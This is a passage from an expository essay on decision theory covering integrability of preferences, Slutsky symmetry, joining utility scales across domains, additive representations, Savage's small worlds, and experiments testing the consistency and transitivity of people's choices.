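Hosoya obtains a similar result for people who know only their current rates and keep moving in some direction that looks better. If both axioms hold, people who start close enough to the stopping point reach it. Those who start farther away also reach it if their path continues indefinitely and stays within a bounded region away from zero amounts. If Ville's axiom fails, some of these processes loop forever.

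### How special are integrable fields?

Hosoya proves that, for three or more goods, the fields satisfying Ville's axiom are nowhere dense among all fields that vary smoothly enough. This means that any region in the space of fields, however small, contains a smaller region with no integrable fields. Part of the argument is that mixing even a tiny amount of a non-integrable field, such as the one behind Gale's example, into an integrable field produces a non-integrable field.

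This theorem describes the space of possible fields. It doesn't show that few people have utility functions, because nobody draws their preferences at random from that space. Triples of angles that add up to 180 degrees are nowhere dense among all triples of numbers, yet the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. Similarly, if people judged every bundle by how well it served one overall aim, their rates would be integrable however unusual such fields are. The theorem does imply that a utility function is a substantial assumption once there are three goods, and that agreement among the rates at each bundle doesn't support it. Rates measured with some error will also generally fail the exact condition, even if the person has a utility function.

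Some failures of integrability may be too small to matter. Hosoya proves that the preferences constructed from planes change only slightly when the rates change slightly. Someone whose field is close to an integrable one will therefore rank most pairs of bundles as a utility function would, and the exceptions will be nearly tied. It can then be more useful to know how far the field is from integrable than whether it is integrable. For finite sets of comparisons, this distance can be measured by splitting the comparisons into a part that fits a utility function and a part that doesn't.

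### Slutsky symmetry

Rates of exchange are hard to observe, so economists usually work with a demand function, which gives the amount ξᵢ(p, m) of each good i that a person buys at prices p and income m. The Slutsky matrix collects the effects of compensated price changes. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly and the person receives just enough extra income to afford their old bundle. The entry for tea and coffee is the resulting change in tea purchases per unit of the price rise. For goods i and j, it is

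σᵢⱼ = ∂ξᵢ/∂pⱼ + ξⱼ ∂ξᵢ/∂m.

The matrix is symmetric if σᵢⱼ = σⱼᵢ for every pair of goods. A rise in the price of coffee then changes tea purchases by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of tea changes coffee purchases.

The corresponding matrix for rates of exchange is the Antonelli matrix. It measures all values in units of one good, here good 3. Each entry shows how the value of one good changes when the person gets more of another and gives up enough of good 3 to stay indifferent. At the bundle (1, 1, 1), the effect of good 2 on the value of good 1 and the reverse effect are both −1 in the first of the two fields above. In the second field, they are 1 and −2. Condition (B) holds exactly when the Antonelli matrix is symmetric. Samuelson showed in 1950 that, if the rates and the demand function are both differentiable, the Antonelli matrix is the inverse of part of the Slutsky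 matrix, so either both are symmetric or neither is.

In 1971 Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved the standard result on recovering utility from demand. Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, sets out the theorem and its proof. The theorem assumes that the person always spends the whole budget, that demand is differentiable, and that its response to income stays bounded over any limited range of prices. If the Slutsky matrix is also symmetric and negative semidefinite everywhere, then there is a utility function that ranks each bundle the person buys above every other bundle they could afford, among those they ever buy. Negative semidefiniteness implies that a compensated rise in a good's price never makes the person buy more of it.

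The proof solves for the income μ(p) that the person would need at prices p to be as well off as they were at some starting prices and income. When the price of good i rises slightly, this income must rise by the price increase times the amount ξᵢ of the good that the person buys. So μ must satisfy ∂μ/∂pᵢ = ξᵢ(p, μ(p)) for every good i. After solving these equations, we choose reference prices and define the utility of a bundle as the income the person would need at those prices to be as well off as they would be with the bundle.

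Suppose there are two goods, the price of good 2 is fixed at 1, and a person always spends 40 percent of their income on good 1. If p is the price of good 1, the income μ(p) that keeps the person equally well off satisfies μ′ = 0.4μ/p. The solutions are multiples of p^0.4, so when the price doubles, the person needs about 32 percent more income to be as well off as before. With 1 as the reference price, the utility of what the person buys at price p with income m is m/p^0.4, which is a multiple of x₁^0.4 x₂^0.6, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods.

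When several prices can vary, μ has to satisfy an equation for each of them, so the income the person needs must be the same whether tea or coffee becomes more expensive first. Slutsky symmetry ensures this, because σᵢⱼ is the rate at which ∂μ/∂pᵢ changes with pⱼ, and the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter for a smooth function. Symmetry isn't needed when only one price can vary, because there is only one equation.

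### From local to global solutions

The classical result on such systems of equations is Frobenius's theorem. If demand is continuously differentiable, the equations have a solution around every combination of prices and income exactly when the Slutsky matrix is symmetric. Similarly, for rates of exchange, a utility function exists around each bundle exactly when condition (B) holds.

Both versions guarantee a solution only in some neighbourhood, which may be small. A solution to a differential equation can't always be extended further. For example, y′ = y² with y(0) = 1 has the solution y = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. To compare purchases made at very different prices, we need a solution that extends from each of those prices to the reference prices. Border explains that Hurwicz and Uzawa therefore proved a global version of the theorem, which requires the bound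 on the response to income.

Even when every neighbourhood has a utility function, there may be none for the whole set of options. Suppose the options are places on the shore of a round lake, and at each place a person would prefer to be slightly farther clockwise. On any stretch shorter than the whole shore, the distance clockwise from one end is a utility function. No utility function covers the whole shore, because utility would have to rise at every step of a clockwise walk that ends where it began.

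This can't happen with bundles of goods that always have positive value. Hosoya constructs a global utility function by following the indifference curve from each bundle and recording where it meets a fixed ray. If goods can have negative value, condition (B) no longer guarantees Ville's axiom, and Hosoya cites a counterexample by Gérard Debreu.

Smoothness causes a smaller problem. Debreu also found continuously differentiable rates for which no utility function is twice continuously differentiable. *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem* (Hosoya, 2025) shows that the indifference surfaces are still as smooth as one would expect.

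For estimated demand, it matters more whether small errors in demand lead to small errors in utility. In *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, Hosoya (2024) studies demand functions that may have kinks but whose changes are at most proportional to changes in prices and income over any limited range. The Slutsky conditions need to hold only almost everywhere for these functions. Under further conditions, if estimates of demand converge to the true demand function, the utility functions calculated from them also converge. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977 that two different preference relations can generate the same continuous demand function.

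### Testing symmetry in data

Surveys often record each household's purchases only once, so economists see how purchases vary across people but not how any one person would respond to a different price. Average demand is a poor substitute, because it can violate the Slutsky conditions when everyone maximizes utility and satisfy them even when some people don't maximize utility. Tests of symmetry going back to 1967 also assumed a particular formula for demand, so a rejection could mean that the formula was wrong.

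An alternative is to test whether the average of the individual Slutsky matrices is symmetric. Kono (2025), in *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry*, proves that this can't be tested with only one observation per person. The income term in σᵢⱼ multiplies a person's purchases of one good by how much their purchases of another change with income, and estimating its average requires observing people at two incomes. From single observations, economists can work out only the sum of the average σᵢⱼ and the average σⱼᵢ. Splitting each sum equally always gives a symmetric matrix, so the data can never reject symmetry of the average. The data can reject negative semidefiniteness, which depends only on those sums. Symmetry of the average becomes testable if economists observe each person twice or can limit how strongly demand responds to income.

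In *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, Gunsilius and Sithole (2025) derive a test that doesn't rely on the overall average. They consider people who face the same prices, have the same income and buy the same amounts of two goods. They express the average compensated response within this group in two ways, depending on which good they use first to select the group. If every individual Slutsky matrix is symmetric, the two expressions must be equal. Their test disproves a 2024 conjecture by Maes and Malhotra that such a test was impossible. The equality is necessary for symmetry, but Gunsilius and Sithole don't show that it is sufficient, so the test could miss individual violations. The test also assumes that people's unobserved tastes are unrelated to prices and income after controlling for observed characteristics. If they are related, the test might reject symmetry even when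 it holds.

A household's purchases may also combine the preferences of several people. *It's complicated* (2026) compares couples with singles. A single person who maximizes utility has a symmetric Slutsky matrix, but a couple's matrix can differ from a symmetric one by a matrix of rank one, even if each partner has a utility function. This difference arises because price changes can shift spending power from one partner to the other.

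## When can separate utility scales be joined?

Unlike a ranking or a rate of exchange, a cardinal utility scale measures how much better one option is than another. Each domain's scale has its own zero and unit, so joining two scales means finding what the zero and unit of one correspond to on the other.

### Matching zeros and units

Suppose uA and uB are one person's utility scales for domains A and B. They can be parts of one scale only if uB = a·uA + b for every outcome the domains share, where a is positive. The number a converts the unit, and b shifts the zero.

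Two shared outcomes of unequal value determine a and b in the conversion y = ax + b from one utility scale to the other. Temperature scales work the same way. Water freezes at 0 °C or 32 °F and boils at 100 °C or 212 °F, so a is 1.8 and b is 32. If the scales shared only the freezing point, b would still be 32, but a could be any positive number. A third shared outcome tests the conversion. If someone puts $50 halfway between $0 and $100 at work but 70 percent of the way up in insurance, no values of a and b fit all three amounts.

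If the person is indifferent between an outcome in A and an outcome in B, that pair can serve as a shared outcome, so the domains don't have to contain the same outcomes.

### A ring of scales

Suppose a person's choices about an extra week of leave, a larger flat and a new car fall into three domains. Each domain includes gambles over two of these prizes and the status quo, which has utility 0 in every domain.

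| Prize | Utility in A | Utility in B | Utility in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra week of leave | 1 | 2 | – |
| Larger flat | – | 1 | 3 |
| New car | 1 | – | 5 |

Each pair of domains shares the status quo and one prize, so we can join the scales of any two. The extra week shows that one unit in A equals 2 units in B, the flat shows that one unit in B equals 3 in C, and the car shows that one unit in C equals 1/5 in A. Converting one unit from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 × 3 × 1/5 = 1.2 units instead of 1, so no common scale exists for all three.

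The prizes can be ranked consistently, with the week and the car tied for first and the flat below them, but the gambles conflict. The flat is as good as a 50 percent chance of the week in B and a 60 percent chance of the car in C. Since the week and the car are equally good in A, a 50 percent chance of the car should be as good as a 60 percent chance of the car.

A common scale requires the conversion factors around every ring to multiply to exactly 1, and the zeros to return to where they started. This is much stricter than the condition for merging rankings, where only two of the eight combinations of strict preferences around a ring of three fail. Conversion factors that vary independently will almost never multiply to 1, so small measurement errors can look like a conflict. If the true chances in the example were both 55 percent, errors of five percentage points could produce the mismatch.

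If the domains form a chain and neighbouring domains agree on everything they share, we can convert each new scale to match the previous one. A ring would also require checking that the last converted scale matches the first.

### Scales from trade-offs

Trade-offs between attributes, like gambles, can provide a cardinal scale when preferences have an additive representation. This is a utility function that adds up one term for each attribute, such as a job's leave, salary and commute. If a rise from 20 to 25 days of leave makes up for the same pay cut as a rise from 25 to 30 days, the two rises add the same amount of utility. Additive representations are normally unique except for the zero of each term and the unit shared by all the terms.

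Gérard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) gave conditions for an additive representation. The main one is independence: if two jobs have the same level of some attribute, changing that shared level never changes which job is better. Independence is enough if the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, at least three attributes matter, each attribute varies without gaps, and every combination of levels is possible.

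With only two attributes, independence is too weak. For leave and salary, it holds for anyone who always prefers more of each. The extra requirement, called the Thomsen condition, is that trade-offs add up. Suppose a person is indifferent between the two jobs in each of these pairs:

- 20 days of leave at $52,000, and 25 days at $50,000
- 25 days of leave at $53,000, and 30 days at $52,000

The first five days are worth the increase from $50,000 to $52,000, and the next five are worth the increase from $52,000 to $53,000. All ten days should then be worth the increase from $50,000 to $53,000, so the person should be indifferent between 20 days at $53,000 and 30 days at $50,000. If the person isn't indifferent, no additive utility function can represent their preferences.

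With a third attribute, this condition follows from independence. Suppose both pairs of jobs have a 40-minute commute, and that cutting it to 30 minutes makes up for a drop in salary from $52,000 to $50,000. Then 25 days at $50,000 with a 40-minute commute is as good as 20 days at $52,000 with the same commute, which is as good as 20 days at $50,000 with a 30-minute commute. The first and last of these jobs have the same salary, so by independence they remain equally good if we raise both salaries to $53,000. The job with 25 days at $53,000 and a 40-minute commute is also as good as 30 days at $52,000 with the same commute, which is as good as 30 days at $50,000 with a 30-minute commute. So 20 days at $53,000 and 30 days at $50,000 are equally good when both jobs have a 30-minute commute, as the Thomsen condition requires.

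Debreu's proof uses a geometric result by Gerhard Thomsen. On a graph of leave against salary, the lines of constant leave, the lines of constant salary and the indifference curves form three families. An additive representation exists if we can stretch the two axes so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines.

A group of attributes is separable if preferences over its levels don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we don't have to check this for every group. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) states his theorem. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, then their union, their intersection, the part of each outside the other, and those two parts combined are also separable. For example, if leave and salary are separable as a group, and so are salary and commute, then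 leave and commute are too. Two checks therefore establish that every group of these three attributes is separable. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails under a weaker, "nonstrict" definition of separability.

Keeney proves the corresponding theorem for preferences over gambles and extends it to chains of overlapping groups. He suggests arranging attributes in a table, with a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution, and a column for each time period. Two features and three periods give six attributes. If the property holds for each of the two rows and three columns, it holds for all 62 groups that leave out at least one attribute. The utility function then has an additive or a multiplicative form. For two attributes, it is u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁·u₂, which is additive when the constant k is zero.

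In other cases, attributes are additive only while something else stays fixed. Suppose a person scores jobs by adding points for pay and leave, and ranks the jobs in each of two cities by their totals. Across cities, a total of 1 in the second city is as good as 1 in the first, 2 is as good as 4, and 3 is as good as 9. Each city has an additive scale, but no change of zero and unit makes the totals equal in all three pairs. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally additive utility representations*, give a condition that rules this out. It applies to two equally good jobs, one in each city. If they stay equally good when both improve in pay alone, and also when both improve in leave alone, they must stay equally good when both improve in both ways by the same amounts as before. In the example, when both jobs start at 1, three extra points in the first city match one in the second, whether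 the points come from pay or leave. Making both improvements gives totals of 7 and 3, but 3 in the second city is as good as 9 in the first.

### From regions to the whole domain

The available options often don't include every combination of attributes. Preferences may then have an additive representation around each option but not for the whole domain. In *From local to global additive representation*, Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) show when the local representations can be joined.

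The proof starts with a "cube", a small block of options that contains every combination of levels within some range of each attribute. It then takes a second cube that overlaps the first, and adjusts the zeros and unit of the second cube's additive representation to match the first cube's on the overlap. This works because an additive representation on a cube is unique except for the zero of each attribute's scale and the unit that all the scales share. The proof repeats this step with further cubes until they cover the domain.

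The theorem assumes that the domain has no boundary points and that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and increasing in each attribute. A global additive representation then exists if three kinds of set are connected, meaning that each is in one piece:

- **The whole domain.** Otherwise the process stops at the edge of one piece, and nothing fixes the scales on the others.
- **Every set of options with a given level of one attribute.** Otherwise distant regions can require different scales for the same attribute.
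- **Every set of equally good options.** Otherwise the function can misrank options that are far apart, even if it ranks all nearby options correctly.

In *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, Wakker (1993) illustrates the conflict between distant regions with three rectangles in a U shape. The left and right rectangles cover the same levels of the second attribute, from −1 to 2, but only the bottom rectangle joins them. Utility is x₁ + 2x₂ on the right for positive levels of the second attribute, and x₁ + x₂ everywhere else. We can join the bottom rectangle to either side, but an additive formula for all three would need the second attribute's term to rise with both slope 1 and slope 2 over the same levels. As in the ring of scales, the conflict appears only when we compare the ends.

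Misranking can happen even when every attribute has a consistent scale. Chateauneuf and Wakker give a counterexample in which the local formula is x₁ + x₂. It gives (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4) the same value, 0.2, but the person isn't indifferent between them.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be the pay and leave of a job relative to the current one, each between −4 and 2. Suppose every job on offer is worse than the current one in pay, leave or both. The person ranks jobs by x₁ + x₂, but doubles the total if it is positive and the job offers more leave than the current one. The jobs (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4) both total 0.2, but the first scores 0.4 and the second 0.2. The doubling doesn't affect comparisons between nearby jobs, because jobs with positive totals form two separate groups, one with more leave and the other with more pay. So x₁ + x₂ is a correct local formula everywhere.

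x₁ + x₂ also correctly ranks all the jobs with lower pay, and all the jobs with less leave. Each set contains every combination within its range, so its additive representation must be x₁ + x₂ with some choice of zeros and unit. The sets overlap in the jobs that are worse in both respects, so both must use the same choice. Any additive function for the whole domain would therefore rate (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4) equally, which the person does not, so no such function exists. If the person had never compared the two groups, x₁ + x₂ would reproduce all their preferences, but it would add comparisons that they might reject.

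When every combination of levels is available, all three conditions hold. We can then get from any option to any equally good one by trading off two attributes at a time, without ever becoming better or worse off. In the job example, the path from (−1.4, 1.6) to (1.6, −1.4) would pass through (0.1, 0.1), which is not available. The conditions also hold when the levels must be in descending order, as in theories of risk that weight outcomes by their rank. Wakker found several published proofs that used the argument from overlapping regions without adequate safeguards. He thinks the error persisted partly because the mistaken claims seemed to support one another.

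Boundary points can cause a further problem, because a term such as log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero. In an example from Chateauneuf and Wakker, the domain narrows to a tip where one attribute's term goes to plus infinity and the other's to minus infinity, even though the tip has an ordinary place in the ranking.

### How analysts join scales

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* describes how to build a utility function from separate scales. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) reports applications such as choosing sites for airports and power plants. *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) explains that analysts usually identify the attributes, check which are independent, measure a utility function for each and find their relative weights.

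In the additive case, the combined utility function is u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ). Each local function vᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best, and the scaling constant λᵢ converts it to the common scale. An analyst can find the shape of v for salary by asking about salary alone, but must ask about whole jobs to find λ. The analyst can describe a job with the best salary but the worst leave and commute, and ask what chance of the best possible job (with the worst possible job otherwise) would be equally good. That chance is the scaling constant for salary.

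Suppose the answers for salary, leave and commute are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 1, which the additive formula requires because the best job has utility 1. If they added up to 0.8, the additive formula would be wrong, and the analyst might try the multiplicative one.

A scaling constant measures the value of going from the worst level to the best, not the general importance of an attribute. If the range of salaries doubled and utility rose in proportion to salary, the constants would become about 0.67, 0.2 and 0.13, although the person's preferences hadn't changed. Asking how important salary is, without giving a range, therefore doesn't fix the unit. (Harsanyi's theorem on combining several people's utilities also leaves the weights to be found in some other way.)

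Scales from trade-offs and scales from gambles may not match, even for the same options. If a person ranks bundles by x₁·x₂, then log x₁ + log x₂ gives the same ranking and is additive. But the person may rank gambles by the average of x₁·x₂, and then differences on the logarithmic scale don't predict which gambles they choose. The additive scale also may not measure how strongly they prefer one bundle to another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that many applied papers justify additive value functions by independence alone, without mentioning the extra assumptions about strength of preference.

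Attributes often interact, so a sum of single-attribute terms doesn't fit. A generalized additive model has one term for each group of attributes, and the groups can overlap. For a rental car, the formula might be u₁(size, engine) + u₂(engine, fuel). Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, point out that the separate terms have no fixed meaning. Suppose that, for cars of the same size, u₁ is 10 with a small engine and 5 with a large one. We can subtract 5 from u₁ for small engines and add 5 for large ones, then make the opposite changes to u₂. Every car's total stays the same, but u₁ now ranks the engines in the opposite order.

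Braziunas and Boutilier solve this problem by asking about each group while its neighbours, the attributes that share a group with any of its members, stay at reference levels. A question about size and engine would specify a reference fuel but could ignore attributes in unrelated groups. If a superscript 0 marks a reference level, the full utility is

u(size, engine, fuel⁰) + u(size⁰, engine, fuel) − u(size⁰, engine, fuel⁰).

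The last term prevents double-counting the engine. After the local questions, two questions per group about complete outcomes are enough to join the scales, or one per group if the reference outcome is also the worst.

One experiment applied the method to a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and nearly 62 billion possible configurations. The model had 13 groups and 378 parameters. A program that chose the most informative local question at each step cut the initial loss of utility by at least half within 50 questions, while random questions cut it by at most 20 percent after 100. However, the answers came from simulated users whose utilities fitted the model, and the program already had the information needed to join the scales. The method also includes no question whose answer could contradict earlier answers. The experiment therefore shows that local questions are efficient when a common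 scale exists, but doesn't test whether real people have one.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), a follow-up by the same two researchers, replaces exact questions about complete outcomes with easier ones, such as which of two outcomes the person prefers. The answers may only narrow the scaling constants to a range, but that can be enough to choose well.

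### Savage's small worlds

Descriptions of a decision also differ in how much detail they include. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, a person's preferences among acts reveal both their utilities and the probabilities they assign to states of the world. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls a simplified description of a decision a small world and the full description the grand world. A small-world outcome such as "win a car" is itself uncertain in the grand world because its value depends on what happens afterwards.

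Suppose a person thinks sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow and values gambles over money at their average payout. A ticket to an outdoor concert is worth $30 to them if it is sunny and $10 if it rains, and each additional ticket is worth the same. In a small world whose only prizes are tickets, a ticket has an average value of $20. A bet that pays a ticket if it is sunny is worth half of $30, or $15, and a bet that pays a ticket if it rains is worth half of $10, or $5. An observer who treats every ticket as worth $20 will conclude that the person thinks the chance of sun is 75 percent. All the person's bets on tickets fit this conclusion.

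The error appears when the observer uses this probability for another choice, such as one between a sure $25 and a bet that pays $40 if it is sunny. At a 75 percent chance of sun, the bet is worth $30 and looks better. At the person's real probability, it is worth $20, so they should take the sure $25.

Savage calls a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm. It satisfies all the postulates of his theory, but its probabilities may differ from those of the grand world. He proves that its utilities always carry over, as the ticket's average value of $20 does here. The probabilities carry over only if the average difference in value between prizes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. This condition seems to hold for numbers drawn from a drum, because the value of a car doesn't normally depend on which number wins it. In general, though, checking the condition requires knowledge of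 the grand world. Savage thinks people are unlikely to be misled, but calls the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later linked this discussion to his doubts about assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) notes that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world. But *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) points out that even inside a small world, Savage's axioms alone don't make maximizing expected utility optimal.

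Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by describing outcomes in more detail, such as "a ticket and sun" and "a ticket and rain". I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in Savage's framework, free evidence can't reduce a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) instead uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework to prove a theorem about the value of refining one's values. In that framework, the utility of a coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains.

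## How consistent are people within one kind of choice?

Separate rankings or scales are worth joining only if each one is reasonably coherent. Economists have tested this mainly with choices within a budget, where most people come close to maximizing some utility function. Psychologists have tested it mainly with repeated choices between gambles, where it is hard to tell cyclic preferences from noise.

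### Choices from budgets

In a typical budget experiment, a person divides tokens between two uses many times, at a different exchange rate each time. If the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), some utility function fits them. The efficiency index measures how close the choices come to satisfying GARP.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient under eight or eleven different budgets. A token could be worth, say, one point to the giver and two to the recipient. Eighteen students violated at least one revealed preference axiom, but for most of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations of GARP. Only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. Many students followed a simple rule exactly: 40 kept everything, 25 equalized the payoffs,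 and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more from it.

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on risk with 93 students and staff at Berkeley. Each participant divided tokens between two accounts 50 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average consistency index was 0.937, and nine people scored below 0.80.

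Someone can score high without following expected utility theory. One participant split the tokens almost equally when the two accounts had similar prices, which suggests extreme caution. When the prices differed a lot, the same person put everything into the cheaper account, as someone indifferent to risk would. These habits fit the theory separately but not together.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 25 budgets on a Dutch household panel. A blog post about the study, *Who is rational?* (2011), gives the sample as 1,182 households. The average index was lower, at 0.881. Scores were higher among men, younger people, and people with more income or education. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19 percent more household wealth, but this correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

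### What random choosers would score

A test of GARP shows little if someone choosing at random would often pass it. If two budget lines don't cross, for example, no pair of choices from them can violate GARP, because the smaller budget can't pay for anything on the larger one's line. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating people who pick a random point on every budget line. Choi and colleagues did this with 25,000 simulated people for each of three numbers of budgets:

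| Budgets | No violations | Index above 0.95 | Index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

If a utility maximizer always scores above 0.90, a maximizer facing ten budgets is only about twice as likely as a random chooser to score that high. With 50 budgets, the maximizer is about 2,000 times as likely.

In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 78 percent of random choosers would have violated the axioms with eight budgets, and 95 percent with eleven. Only 10 percent of the students violated them, so they clearly weren't all choosing at random. But a student who passed with eight budgets might have been choosing at random, because 22 percent of random choosers would also pass. A high score in the Dutch experiment could also come from random choices. Choi and colleagues drew the 25 budget lines from the same range as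 in the Berkeley experiment, so more than a quarter of random choosers would have scored above 0.90.

Few people choose completely at random, so beating this benchmark is only weak evidence of consistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used a harder one. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 budgets for risky choices and examined two years of their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. The average index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 and 0.946. For the harder benchmark, they kept each person's budgets but shuffled that person's own spending shares among them 10,000 times. In the risk task, 77 percent of people scored higher than at least 95 percent of their shuffled versions, compared with only 23 percent in the supermarket.

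Someone who spends about 60 percent of the budget on meat every month will score well on consistency whatever order the months are put in. That person may be maximizing a utility function, but the high score is poor evidence that they adjust to prices as a maximizer would.

A person's scores in the two settings were also uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks (on risk, giving and food), the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. We therefore can't assume that someone whose choices are coherent in one domain will be equally coherent in another.

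### Tversky's gambles

All these budgets involved only two goods, such as meat and vegetables or tokens in two accounts. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes two purchases that contradict each other, so these experiments could not have found choices that are consistent in every pair but form a longer cycle.

The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such cycles in 1969 with five gambles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with prizes adjusted for inflation. Their gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by $1.40 and the chance of winning rose by 1/24.

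Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in the chances of winning between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. They would then prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on to the fifth, but would also prefer the fifth to the first.

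Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Each of the eight then chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and found statistically significant cycles for five of the eight people. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the statistical test and confirmed only one of the five. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) used a more accurate method and found cycles for three.

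### How noise can look like a cycle

People often choose differently when they face the same pair again. One explanation is that they have a stable ranking but make errors. Suppose a person ranks a above b and b above c, and independently picks the worse option in each pair with probability e. Three choices, one from each pair, form a cycle if the person errs only on a and c, or errs on the other two pairs but not on a and c. The probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). With an error rate of 20 percent, 16 percent of these sets of three choices contain a cycle, even though the person's ranking has none.

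Repeating the choices helps test whether a person has a stable ranking but sometimes makes errors. If so, and if every error rate is below one half, the person will usually choose the higher-ranked option in each pair. Suppose P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(a, b) and P(b, c) are at least one half, so is P(a, c). A violation rules out a stable ranking with error rates below one half.

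A cycle in a person's majority choices doesn't rule out a consistent ranking that changes from trial to trial. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so from nearest to farthest the places are a, b, c on Monday; b, c, a on Wednesday; and c, a, b on Friday. She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two thirds of the time each. These majorities form a cycle, although her ranking is consistent on each day.

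Changing rankings have limits too. No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so each ranking contains at most two of these three preferences. Averaging over all the rankings a person might have gives

P(a, b) + P(b, c) + P(c, a) ≤ 2.

This is a form of the triangle inequality. If the sum is above 2, changing rankings can't explain the choices, provided that the pair on offer doesn't affect which ranking the person has at the time. With up to five options and no way to express indifference, some mixture of rankings fits the probabilities if and only if the inequality holds for every three options in both directions around the cycle.

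The table shows the results of both tests for the adviser, a second adviser from the same article, and two participants in a 2010 experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports the two participants' choices.

| Person | P(a, b) | P(b, c) | P(c, a) | Sum | Stable ranking with errors | Changing ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
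| First adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | Ruled out | Possible |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 | Possible | Ruled out |
| Participant 26 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.95 | Ruled out | Possible |
| Participant 27 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.15 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The second adviser could have a stable ranking only by making the most errors between a and c, the two options farthest apart. Strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition defined in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), rules this out. It requires P(a, c) to be at least as large as both P(a, b) and P(b, c) when neither of those is below one half. The condition holds if choice probabilities depend only on how far apart the options are on a single utility scale.

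A person might also both change rankings and make errors. If errors on each pair are equally likely in both directions and have a probability below one half, they pull the choice probabilities towards one half. Without errors, Participant 27's probabilities would then have added up to even more than 2.15, so this explanation also fails.

These conclusions treat the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, but someone with no preference between two gambles has about a one in four chance of picking a given one at least 12 times out of 20. The test is also easier to pass by chance when there are fewer options. Random majorities would form a ranking 75 percent of the time with three options (six of the eight possible sets of majority choices), but only 12 percent of the time with five (120 of 1,024).

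### Do the cycles survive?

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether changing rankings could explain Tversky's data. Six of the eight people violated the triangle inequality somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Of the 54 sets of choices, 36 satisfied every inequality and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly. Chance alone would produce about that many significant violations at the 5 percent level.

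In simulations, their test rejected 77 percent of randomly generated choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce, so it probably would have detected large violations but could have missed small ones. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists two other failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern, both by Birnbaum and colleagues.

Ranyard and colleagues object that changing rankings can fit the data without being the best explanation. They analysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, comparing transitive models with models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. In their main model, a person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can produce cycles. For 41 of the 90 people with usable data, the best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity, and for 26 of those 41 it also violated the triangle inequality.

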